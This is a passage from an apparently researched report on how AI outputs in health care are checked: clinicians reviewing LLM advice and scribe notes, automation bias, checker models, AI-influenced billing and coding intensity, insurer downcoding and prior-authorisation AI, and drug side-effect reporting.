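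In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine. The clinical officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48 (42%). Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result. The panel also identified 118 consultations in which the advice had removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, slightly more than the 115 in which it was potentially harmful.

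The same clinics then ran a randomised trial of a version that gave advice automatically, and found the opposite problem, as clinicians often appeared to disregard good advice. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers. The officers with AI wrote better notes, but treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly (2.2% with AI and 2.0% without). Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert about the clinician's plan. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, but judged the clinician's response justified in only 284. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses therefore concerned sound advice, which the clinicians had presumably ignored or followed only in part. Reviewers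 who reject more of the tool's output, good and bad alike, will let fewer errors through but will also lose much of what it gets right.

Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of wholesale copying. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the trial did not plant errors, so it could not measure how often doctors catch them.

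### When a doctor and a model beat both

A doctor and a model together sometimes outperform either alone, but less often than one would expect. Hospitals often justify human review by saying that the pair will do better. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People did better with AI help than without it in 85% of the studies, but on average the pair did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

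Trials with language models fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises them, reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested more structured ways of working, in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better with both than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

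Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors in dermatology, who made 736 decisions in total. For each question, the doctor answered alone, then saw the answer and citations given by an AI tool called CORA, and could change their answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every one.

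The doctors could have done better still. Doctor and tool were both wrong in only 44 of the 736 decisions, so a doctor who always recognised which of the two answers was right would have scored 94%. The doctors adopted CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where only it was right, and kept their own in 65% of the cases where only they were right.

A doctor and a model are more likely to succeed together if they make mistakes on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this decides whether a second reader adds any safety, and proposes that health systems audit how much the errors overlap. The order of work also matters. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which pairs outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered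 the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other. Giving a clinician a complete draft that only needs a signature is much closer to a handover.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot on their minds. The doctors in most of the experiments above had a single case in front of them. A family doctor answering portal messages between appointments has less time and more interruptions, and may well catch a smaller share of errors.

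Fluent writing probably makes errors harder for clinicians to catch, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. To test it, researchers would need to give doctors the same errors in polished and clumsy text.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Comparing a draft reply with the record can't reveal a mistake that is already in the record, such as Anna's 10 mg.

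Later software can also repeat an error in the record in a form that looks reasonable. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted AI-written text with unsupported diagnoses into old hospital records and asked language models to summarise the records. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and found that an inserted diagnosis had reappeared in ten of them, always as a "possible" condition. A doctor reading such a summary can't tell whether a model or a colleague first suggested the diagnosis.

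Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, which is known as the low prevalence effect. The misled doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half their cases, which keeps a reviewer more alert than one bad draft in 20 or one in 400. The effect therefore suggests that clinicians catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in these trials.

Finally, doctors who rarely do a task themselves may lose the skill they need to check the AI's work. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, add that a hospital whose staff have lost that skill will find it hard to switch off a model that has started to fail. They recommend that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI. They describe skill loss as a risk but don't measure it.

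### How many errors survive

The number of errors left after review is the number of drafts multiplied by the share with an error and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The error rate used here comes from the scribe pilot in which Taylor's doctors judged that 5.3% of drafts (53 in every 1,000) could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

If doctors catch a quarter of these errors, the lower end of the range for replies to patients, they correct 13 and miss about 40. If they catch 65%, the rate at which Chanda's doctors kept a right answer despite wrong advice, they correct 34 and miss about 19. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day signs 1,000 in ten working weeks, and so would sign between two and four seriously flawed notes a week.

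This is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular hospital. It assumes one serious error per flawed draft, an equal chance of catching each error, and no new errors from editing. The error rate comes from a 2024 product, and both catch rates come from other tasks. A doctor may catch more errors in a note about a visit they attended than in a reply to a patient. On the other hand, Taylor's doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the 53 may be too low. The 65% is also generous, because Chanda's doctors committed to an answer before they saw the tool's, which a doctor opening a finished draft has not done.

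By the same calculation, a better model can fail to make care safer. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 26.5 per 1,000, but doctors check less carefully because they see fewer errors, and their catch rate falls from 65% to 25%. They would then miss about 20 errors per 1,000, one more than before the update. Such a large drop in vigilance may be unlikely, but a hospital that tracks only the quality of its drafts would not notice it.

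### Links to the source

The simplest remedy is to let the reviewer see where a statement came from. An AI scribe could link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording that supports it. A reviewer who clicked on "10 mg" could then hear that the doctor had said "five". *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of patients' records, concluded that doctors may need this kind of access to the source. It also found that missing information was the main problem, which links do little to fix because omitted information has no sentence in the note to link from.

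Chanda's study tested links under more demanding conditions, with mixed results. Doctors judged that about 61% of the cited sources supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, compared with 34% if none did. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (35%) if a citation seemed to support CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) if none did. These numbers are small, and the study didn't randomly assign which answers had convincing citations, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been the most plausible ones anyway.

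The risk may be smaller for a scribe's note, because a recording of the word "five" leaves less to interpret than a medical citation does. A guideline can be genuine and relevant and still not apply to the patient.

Links also take time to use. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases, with each section of text next to the chart it described. They found it easy to find the information they needed and changed only about 8% of the content, but they reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything.

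### A second model as checker

A second model can check every draft without getting tired, but someone has to deal with its false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a checking model compared each claim in an AI's answers with European heart guidelines and sent doubtful ones back for correction. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and only 32 of the final answers (1.7%) still had a real error. About half of the checker's objections were wrong. That hardly matters when software does the rechecking, but a doctor who gets that many false warnings will soon start ignoring them.

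Checkers are much worse at catching missing information. In tests by Fox and colleagues, a model asked whether a note was accurate and complete flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. One version of their method of checking notes fact by fact caught only about a quarter of the notes with an omission, but it wrongly flagged just 2.7% of the complete ones. It also named the fact that appeared to be missing, so a doctor could check the warning quickly.

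A hospital also needs to know how strict the checker's instructions are. In their audit of scribes, Fox and colleagues showed that changing only those instructions can produce very different error rates for the same notes.

One trial used other models to direct doctors' attention instead of replacing it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a score averaged from the ratings of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the most direct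 evidence that a remedy works. The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped, or whether doctors would still look at the light after months of seeing it nearly always green.

### Audits and monitoring across tasks

Auditing a random sample of signed notes is a good way to measure errors but a poor way to stop them. In the worse case above, 40 seriously flawed notes per 1,000 survived. An auditor who perfectly reviewed 5% of those 1,000 notes would find about two of the 40. That sample of 50 would still give the auditor an 87% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to show that the hospital has a problem. If the hospital also keeps the drafts and recordings, it can use the audit to measure what share of errors its doctors catch, which the published scribe studies don't report.

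Kellogg and colleagues propose a broader system called capability-based monitoring. Hospitals usually monitor software one task at a time, but a single language model may write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients. All three depend on its ability to summarise, so the system would pool results from tasks that rely on the same ability. In their hypothetical example, staff report missing information too rarely in each task for anyone to see a pattern. When the reports are pooled, staff can see that the model drops facts when its input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the input, and all three tasks improve.

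Under two-tier checking, other models and automatic measures would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review flagged cases and periodically recheck the screening models. Smaller hospitals could manage with simple samples and manual review, while very risky uses would keep individual oversight.

The idea is sensible but has not been tested in a trial. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that it would be expensive, that it depends on human experts to label errors, and that hospitals have little insight into vendors' models. Fox's results add a more specific difficulty, because the hypothetical example depends on detecting missing information, which the screening models do worst. Pooling reports from three tasks can strengthen a weak signal, but if a checker flags complete and incomplete notes at nearly the same rate, most of the reports the hospital pools will be false alarms.

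## Who checks billing codes suggested by AI, and the claims built on them?

Up to six checkers can review an American billing code: a professional coder, the clinician, the hospital's compliance staff, the insurer's software, Medicare's auditors and, rarely, the Department of Justice. Most of them compare the code with the clinical note, but few can check the note against the visit, so a false statement that an AI scribe put in the note can pass every one of them. Billing has gone up where doctors use AI scribes, and researchers can't yet say how much of the increase is payment for work that doctors used to leave out of their notes and how much is inflated billing.

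### How a note becomes money

A claim for a visit includes diagnosis codes, which give the patient's conditions, and procedure codes, which describe what the clinician did. Even an ordinary office visit has a procedure code, with a level from 1 to 5 that depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how much time the doctor spent. Many AI scribes now suggest both kinds of code along with the note, according to a document from ASPE, the planning office of the US health department.

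The value of a code depends on how the insurer pays. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) describe the main arrangements in *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*. Under fee-for-service, the insurer pays for each visit, and pays more for visits coded at a higher level. For a hospital stay, the insurer pays a fixed sum for the type of case, and a second diagnosis such as anaemia can move the stay into a higher-paying category. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run plans for people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those over 65. The government pays the plan a sum for each member and increases it for members with more serious diagnoses, which is called risk adjustment. The extra money goes to the plan, and doctors get a share only if their contract says so.

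The insurer's software checks the claim and pays, reduces or denies it. An auditor may ask for the note months or years later.

A fuller note can support a higher billing level for the same visit. Anna, the invented patient whose ankles swelled after she started a new tablet, goes back to her doctor, who considers heart failure, weighs up sending her to hospital and decides on urgent tests instead. In a hurry, the doctor might write only that her ankles are swollen, that the tablet is the likely cause and that she should stop it. That note supports a level 3 visit. A scribe's draft would include the discussion of heart failure and the hospital, and could support level 5.

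Medicare's fee schedule assigns each service relative value units for the doctor's work, practice costs and malpractice insurance, and multiplies them by a dollar rate, which was $32.35 in 2025. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, give the values for the doctor's work as 1.30 units at level 3 and 2.80 at level 5. For that work, Medicare therefore pays $42.06 with the short note and $90.58 with the full note, a difference of $48.52. For one such visit a day over 220 working days, the difference comes to about $10,700 a year.

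Anna got the same care either way. If her doctor did weigh up a hospital admission, level 5 is correct and the short note would have cost the practice money. If the doctor only remarked in passing that she didn't need the hospital, and the scribe wrote this up as a considered decision, her insurer overpays, though the claim would be identical in both cases.

### How well language models assign codes

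A 2024 study in *NEJM AI* found that GPT-4 and similar models gave the exact code less than half the time when asked to recall it from its description. Newer systems don't have to rely on memory. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), by de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, used a search engine to find candidate codes for 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, then had 33 models choose among them. The study scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of suggested codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model finds. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8, and ten scored above 0.85. However, short phrases are much easier to code than whole notes.

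Extra training also helps. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), an open model, Llama 3-70B, scored 0.180 on exact diagnosis codes before training on synthetic clinical notes and 0.704 after. The trained model scored 0.864 on finding the right broad category, and 0.629 when it had to give both the exact code and the evidence for it. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found a similar gap with German cancer records, as the models recognised a tumour diagnosis far more reliably than they assigned its code. Today's commercial products use newer models and may well do better. But the details that models find hardest can matter most for payment. For example, "anaemia" and "acute anaemia from blood loss" belong to the same broad group of conditions, but the second can raise the price of a hospital stay.

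These scores don't show an insurer whether a model's errors raise or lower spending, or whether the notes it codes are accurate. F1 treats a code that is too expensive and one that is too cheap as equally wrong, so two models with the same score could have opposite effects on spending. A model can also code a note perfectly when the note is wrong. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), from a trade blog for coders, describes a University of California, Irvine, preprint on 62,811 pairs of draft and edited note sections. Clinicians added words such as "possible" to the drafts more often than they removed them, which suggests that the drafts were often too definite. In outpatient risk adjustment, coders aren't allowed to code a diagnosis that is only probable. If Anna's doctor says her swelling could be heart failure but the draft records heart failure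 as definite, a model that codes the draft correctly will code a serious disease she may not have.

Omissions have the opposite effect. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) points out that nobody can code a chronic condition the scribe left out, so the payment will be too low.

### Do AI scribes raise coding intensity?

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) brought insurers, hospitals and investors together. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Advisory Board (2026) that in private all three groups thought it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity", which is how severe or complex the billed codes make patients and visits appear. The groups disagree about whether the higher codes are justified.

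The best-controlled outpatient figures come from the University of California, San Francisco. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors who started using an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have. UCSF puts the gain at 5.8%, and it is worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often.

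Much of that gain probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.8 more visits a week, which would account for at least 1.04 of the 1.81 units, at 1.30 to 2.80 units per visit. Billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units, or about $1.29. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Billing data also can't show whether the higher charges were accurate.

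Figures from the companies that sell scribes are much larger. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), the report on the January meeting, cites a vendor's case study in which a health system gained $1,004 per clinician per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky cite a vendor's account of a Virginia system where diagnoses that count towards risk adjustment rose 14% per visit. Vendors choose customers with above-average results for their advertising, so these figures are probably not typical.

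Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 doctors at another academic network as it gave them access to Abridge, a widely used scribe. Doctors with access had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. The paper reports a gain of 35 units a month and calls this about 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is 15% of 226.8, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Aslim and colleagues write in the introduction that the extra high-level visits reflect care that doctors delivered, but in the results they write only that the shift "need not indicate upcoding", which means billing for more than the care justifies. Nobody compared the codes with the recordings, which would be necessary to support the stronger claim.

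Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* also favours the view that doctors used to bill too little. At six health systems that had adopted AI scribes, the share of existing patients' visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the analysis has no comparison group, and much of the period predates the wide use of scribes. The period also includes a 2021 change in the rules for choosing a level. The figures therefore show that coding has become more intense but provide almost no evidence about whether AI caused the increase.

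The strongest evidence of inflated coding comes from insurers and concerns hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026), Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues at Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics firm tied to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, looked at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. At hospitals where the diagnosis was growing fast, it rose from 4.0% of maternity stays in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of stays in two years, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

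Better record-keeping doesn't easily explain that audit's findings, but the wider comparison is weaker evidence. Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, so more correct diagnoses wouldn't necessarily mean more transfusions. Other hospitals were already recording the diagnosis in 7.9% of maternity stays, so roughly half of the rise to 12.3% could be catching up to that rate. The researchers did not know which hospitals used AI for these claims, and they link the increase to AI because the two happened at about the same time.

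The same group's dollar estimates need similar caution. In March, HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reported that Blue Health Intelligence attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to AI-enabled coding. It also quoted a hospital-side expert who attributed the increase to more accurate documentation. In September, Emerson's *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (2026) reported a figure of $942 million through 2025. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The insurers noted that software can derive such a diagnosis from a single laboratory value.

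The American Hospital Association (AHA) offers another explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), which says that patients really are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved out of hospital. A standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that measure from the same codes, so it can't show that the codes are right. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* that companies making billing tools blame the payment system instead of AI.

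They have a point, because even perfectly accurate codes would raise spending. Insurers and Medicare set today's prices when busy doctors left much of their work out of the note. If scribes now capture that work, the same care costs more until the price per visit falls. Most participants at the PHTI meeting favoured such price changes. The outpatient evidence therefore fits a modest increase that may be largely legitimate, while the maternity audit points to overbilling at one hospital system, whether or not AI was involved.

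### The hospital's own checkers

A professional coder decides which codes the note supports, and can catch a "probable" condition that software has coded as certain. But coders have to assume the note is true. Some hospitals are also ending coders' review of individual claims. In a late 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital respondents, cited by Wennberg and colleagues, 45% were testing or using autonomous coding, in which software assigns the codes. Coders may then supervise the software by reviewing only samples or flagged claims, instead of checking every claim.

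The clinician who confirms the codes is the only checker who was at the visit, but clinicians gain little from choosing a lower billing level. Aslim and colleagues explain that doctors' contracts typically add a bonus to a base salary, based largely on the units billed. The doctors in their study also left 80% to 90% of the scribe's text unchanged. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend switching off automatic acceptance so that a clinician must actively review the diagnoses and billing items.

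Compliance staff audit a hospital's claims for errors that could get it into trouble. They work for the hospital, which earns more from higher codes, so this isn't an external check. But the hospital has to repay money and may face penalties if an outside auditor finds a pattern of overbilling first, so compliance staff have a reason to look for it. The most useful audit would compare recordings with signed notes, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky suggest. Trilliant Health argues that scribes make disputes easy to settle because they create a digital record of each visit. But at the network Aslim's team studied, that record lasts 30 days, so an audit a year later would find only the note.

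### The insurer's software

An insurer receives the codes first and sees the note only if it asks. Some insurers try to limit spending on high-level visits by using software that automatically lowers the code, a practice called downcoding. Cigna announced that from October 2025 it would reduce many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Other programs compare each doctor with colleagues who have similar patients.

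The AHA objects that insurers often cut payments without reading the records, then reverse the cuts on appeal. According to PHTI, several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. The study of San Francisco's doctors found no rise in denials, but it ended in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began.

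This software can find a doctor whose codes are unusual. It is less useful when most doctors adopt AI scribes and their codes rise together, because the average rises too. Across-the-board cuts also affect practices that never bought a scribe, and PHTI notes that these tend to be smaller, rural or independent.

If Cigna's rule lowered Anna's visit from level 5 to level 4, her doctor could appeal and send in the note. A reviewer would see the discussion of heart failure and the hospital in it, and restore level 5. The reviewer would have confirmed that the code matched the note, but would not know whether the discussion took place.

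### Medicare's auditors

Medicare's contractors review some claims before payment and others afterwards. An auditor requests the records behind a sample of claims and checks whether the records support the codes. In Medicare Advantage, auditors check whether the medical record supports each sampled diagnosis that raised a plan's payment. A false diagnosis in a fluent AI-written note may pass this check more easily than a true one missing from a hurried human note.

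Medicare also reduces all Medicare Advantage plans' risk scores to offset the general rise in coding. This protects the budget without requiring proof about any particular patient, but it costs plans with accurate codes as much as those with inflated codes.

Auditors were dealing with this problem long before AI scribes. Wennberg and colleagues cite the health department's inspector general, who found that hospital billing in Medicare became steadily more expensive between 2014 and 2019. This is another reason to be wary of blaming AI for every increase since.

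### What "knowingly" means when software chose the code

The most serious check is the False Claims Act, a federal law that applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. That could include a software vendor. The penalty is up to three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. Private whistleblowers, such as a hospital's own coders, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

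Under the Act, a person acts "knowingly" if they know that the information is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough. In a 2023 case against the pharmacy operator SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" refers to what the defendant knew and believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed.

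Software has no beliefs, so a court would examine what the people using it knew. Suppose a coding tool wrongly adds blood-loss anaemia to the claims of mothers on Medicaid, the partly federally funded public insurance for people on low incomes. A hospital that tests the tool, finds the error, fixes it and repays the money has probably only made a mistake. If its audit shows that four in five of these diagnoses are wrong and managers leave the tool running, they know that they are submitting false claims. If they cancel the audit because they expect it to find errors, that is deliberate ignorance.

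A hospital that never tested the tool is harder to judge. Trusting a reputable product might be only careless, but it looks more like reckless disregard if the vendor had promised higher revenue, the diagnosis then jumped from 3% to 23% of maternity stays, and nobody asked why. The fact that the software suggested a code is therefore a partial defence at most, and it gets weaker with every warning the hospital receives. Providers must also generally return a Medicare or Medicaid overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, so an innocent error can become a violation if the hospital discovers it and keeps the money.

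Large cases so far have centred on Medicare Advantage. Trilliant Health cites Kaiser Permanente's agreement to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of fraudulent coding, and the AHA cites a March 2026 settlement in which Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million. These cases show that the government will pursue inflated diagnoses, but they don't establish how courts will treat reliance on a generative model. The Act protects only federal money. The private insurance claims in Wennberg's study mostly fall outside it, so the insurers have to rely on contracts, state law and their own audits.

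### AI on the paying side

Insurers also use AI in prior authorisation, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. The reviewer decides whether the care is necessary, not whether a code matches a note. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began on January 1, 2026. It covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

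Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. As Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, each company earns a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The two main safeguards are that a human clinician must review every denial and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

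The second safeguard depends on patients or their doctors appealing. In Medicare Advantage, according to PHTI, they appeal 12% of prior-authorisation denials and win 82% of those appeals. If WISeR had the same rates, a company that issued 100 denials would lose its payment on about ten and keep it on about 90. Many of those 90 denials might be correct, but 88 would not have been appealed, so nobody outside the company would have checked them.

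The program started badly. Hanson describes letters from Medicare's administrators showing that the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters by late February. The companies that replied blamed the rushed launch and said they had fixed most of the problems. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from doctors and patients. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain. The group says they include reports of harm to patients. The letters don't show how individual patients fared.

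WISeR seems to reduce treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%. Untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. Medicare chose these services because it considers them prone to waste, but the study can't distinguish useless injections from ones patients needed.

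The WISeR pilot was still running in November 2026 and was scheduled to continue until the end of 2031. The Government Accountability Office found in May that Medicare's administrators should have submitted the document launching the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The stopgap spending law that left WISeR running expires on December 11.

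California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, regulates insurers' use of AI. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have since passed related laws. Such state laws generally don't apply to Medicare or to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, because federal law governs both.

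SB 1120 requires a person to be involved in denials, but it doesn't say how long that person must spend on each one. A clinician who agrees with hundreds of recommended denials a day may comply with the law and still be subject to automation bias. The law also probably doesn't cover downcoding, since cutting a visit from level 5 to level 4 is a dispute about price, not whether the patient needed care. That gap helps explain why legislators in Missouri and Indiana wanted separate bills.

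### Do opposed interests make a good check?

Hospitals want to be paid more and insurers want to pay less, so each has a reason to look for the other's errors. This mutual checking works best when a lot of money is at stake and both sides can see the evidence. In the maternity audit, for example, an insurer noticed an expensive change, had an obstetrician read the charts, and found a problem that the hospital had either missed or tolerated.

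Small errors may not be worth disputing. Trilliant Health puts the difference in payment between neighbouring visit levels at roughly $10 to $40. An appeal can easily cost more than that in staff time, so a wrong downcode will often stand, and so will a wrong upcode if the insurer has to pay someone to read the note. Software makes disputes cheaper for both sides. Participants at the PHTI meeting described "bot wars", in which one side's software generates requests and the other's generates replies. PHTI estimates that each round of a prior-authorisation request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, and it found no evidence yet that AI has reduced costs overall.

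The interests of insurers and providers also partly align. In Medicare Advantage, an extra diagnosis raises the plan's income, and the doctor may get a share. If a scribe turns "possible heart failure" into "heart failure", neither the plan nor a doctor who gets a share has a financial reason to correct it, and taxpayers pay the difference. The AHA complains that insurers describe their members as sick when the government is paying and as healthy when a hospital sends a bill. Private insurers can recover higher costs by raising the premiums that employers and workers pay the following year.

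Some errors don't affect payment, so neither side has a financial reason to look for them. Anna's wrong dose is one example, because no billing code contains it. Software may also replace a diagnosis with a different one that pays the same. The claim goes through, but the wrong disease stays in the patient's record, where the next doctor may believe it, and in the claims data that researchers use. An allergy missing from the record may add no costs until a doctor prescribes the drug.

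Patients have the strongest interest in finding these errors, and they could sometimes spot them. Anna, for example, would know that nobody had told her she had heart failure. But her insurer's statement is more likely to show a price than a diagnosis. If she pays 20% of the bill, the extra $48.52 for her doctor's work costs her $9.70, which is unlikely to make her ask for the codes.

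## Who checks AI that processes reports of drug side effects?

Drug companies must by law collect reports of suspected side effects, assess them and pass them to regulators, even when software does part of the work. Their drug-safety staff check most of what the AI produces, and government inspectors examine each company's system from time to time. These rules are stricter than those for clinical notes or billing codes. But most checking starts once a report is in the system, so it often misses reports that software wrongly rejected on arrival, and it can't find the many reactions that nobody reported.

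### The path of a report

CIOMS traces today's international exchange of case reports to a programme that the World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 1968 in response to the disaster caused by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

A report starts as a message, such as a letter from a doctor, a call to the company's helpline or an article in a medical journal. A person or software has to notice that it describes a possible side effect. Anna's nurse makes this easy by writing to the maker specifically to report one. It is harder when a caller complains about a faulty bottle cap and mentions in passing that the tablets make her dizzy.

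A valid report needs four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. A patient counts as identifiable if the report gives just their age or sex. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. If an element is missing, the company should ask for it and, under European guidance, keep the incomplete report on file.

Staff then look for duplicates. If Anna also tells the regulator about her ankles, she will have two records, and enough duplicates can make a reaction look more common than it is. Wrongly merging the records of two 58-year-old women who both had swollen ankles deletes a case. Next, staff code each reaction using a standard term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. One coder might file Anna's complaint under "peripheral swelling" and another under "joint swelling", and splitting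 similar reports between two terms makes a pattern harder to see. Someone also writes the narrative, a short account of what happened and in what order.

A drug-safety specialist then judges how likely the medicine is to have caused the reaction, whether the product information already lists the reaction, and whether it was serious. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens their life, leads to a hospital stay or causes lasting disability. In the EU, a company has 15 days to submit a serious case and 90 days to submit any other. In the US, the 15-day limit applies to cases that are both serious and unexpected, and most other cases go into periodic reports. These periods start when the company first has all four elements. If software wrongly marks a serious European case as non-serious, the regulator may receive it 75 days late.

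One report rarely proves anything, so companies and regulators search for signals, which are patterns across many reports that suggest a new risk. A common method compares proportions. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about Anna's tablet, 20 of which mention a sudden severe headache, and a million reports about other medicines, 5,000 of which mention one. The proportional reporting ratio is 2% divided by 0.5%, or 4. Analysts often take a closer look when the ratio reaches 2, though a high ratio can have causes other than the drug, such as a news story that prompted patients to report. CIOMS counts such calculations, in routine use since the late 1990s, as the field's first real AI, in a simple rule-based form.

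### Who answers for it in law

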